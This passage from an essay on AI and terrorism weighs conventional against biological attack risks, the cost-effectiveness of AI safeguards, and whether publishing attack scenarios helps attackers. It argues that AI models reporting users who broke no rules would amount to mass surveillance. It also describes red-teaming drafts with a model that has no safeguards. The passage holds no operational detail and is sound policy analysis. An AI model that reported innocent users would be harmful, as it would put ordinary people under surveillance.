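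Brobst's main evidence is that similar attacks can kill very different numbers of people. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing 168, while the San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris 130. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

This is plausible, but the examples also weaken his argument. The Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed from military training, published manuals and a white-supremacist novel, more than 25 years before ChatGPT. The Paris attackers had the support of an organisation. AI could help more people plan like these attackers, but planning was only part of what made them so deadly.

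Brian Fishman (*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, 2026) also thinks that simpler attacks get too little attention, especially those with cheap autonomous weapons. He expects such attacks within the next few years. Unlike Brobst, he still ranks new biological weapons and several other dangers above simpler AI-assisted terrorism. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, and he discloses that his company sells safety services to AI developers.

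A rough comparison supports Fishman's ranking. Suppose AI made one attack a year as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing instead of the Boston Marathon bombing, adding 163 deaths. If AI also raised the annual chance of a biological attack that killed a million people by about 1 in 6,000, that would add as many expected deaths. Nobody can rule out an increase that small, so it would be rash to take effort away from biological safeguards.

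However, extra money is not always best spent on the larger danger. Suppose biological attacks cause 1,000 expected deaths a year and conventional attacks cause 200. If companies have already taken the easy steps against biological attacks, another $10 million might prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, or 10. If they have done little about conventional attacks, the same money might prevent 10 per cent of those deaths, or 20. Brobst is therefore right that companies should look for cheap improvements in safeguards against conventional attacks, even if CBRN attacks remain the greater danger.

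Instructions for simple weapons are already easy to find, so an AI model's refusal often only delays an attacker. Reporting users who have broken no rules is a more serious problem, because plotters are so rare that even an accurate filter would mostly flag innocent people. An AI company could sensibly report explicit threats, but reporting every question about weapons would be a form of mass surveillance.

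### Does publishing a scenario help attackers?

A published scenario can inform attackers as well as defenders. The Oklahoma City bombers were influenced by a novel that its author meant as a plan. Warnings can have a similar effect. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

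The memo is good evidence that terrorists pay attention to public warnings, but al-Qaeda then spent time and money on a biological programme that never produced a usable weapon. A warning may waste an attacker's effort if it draws attention to a difficult method, but it is much more dangerous if the method is easy.

Whether publishing an attack scenario does more good than harm depends largely on whether defenders act on it. Suppose a published scenario raises the number of attempts by 10 per cent but leads to defences that cut the success rate from 20 to 15 per cent. Expected harm falls by 17.5 per cent (1.1 × 0.75 = 0.825). If nobody improves the defences, it rises by 10 per cent. Brian Jenkins publicly described a suicide hijacking in 1989, but his warning did little to help defenders, and airlines did not strengthen their cockpit doors until after 2001. No known evidence suggests that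 al-Qaeda got the idea from him.

Secondary cockpit barriers are a more encouraging case, but progress has been slow. The main American pilots' union began campaigning for them after the September 11 attacks, which meant telling the public why the existing doors were not enough. Congress passed a law in 2018. According to Runway Girl Network (2026), by August 2026 all new airliners for American passenger airlines had to have the barriers, with very limited exemptions, but the union was still asking for them on older aircraft. The FAA said in 2023 that nobody had breached a cockpit since the attacks, so the campaign seems to have done no harm so far, and Congress might never have acted without public pressure.

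A sensible compromise is to publish the kind of attack, the harm it could do and the missing defence, and to give the detailed steps only to people who can fix the problem. Voters and legislators rarely need those steps to decide whether to pay for a defence. This compromise protects less than it used to, because a capable AI model may be able to work out some of the withheld details. Researchers can test for that before they publish by giving the draft to a model without safeguards and asking specialists whether its answers would help an attacker.
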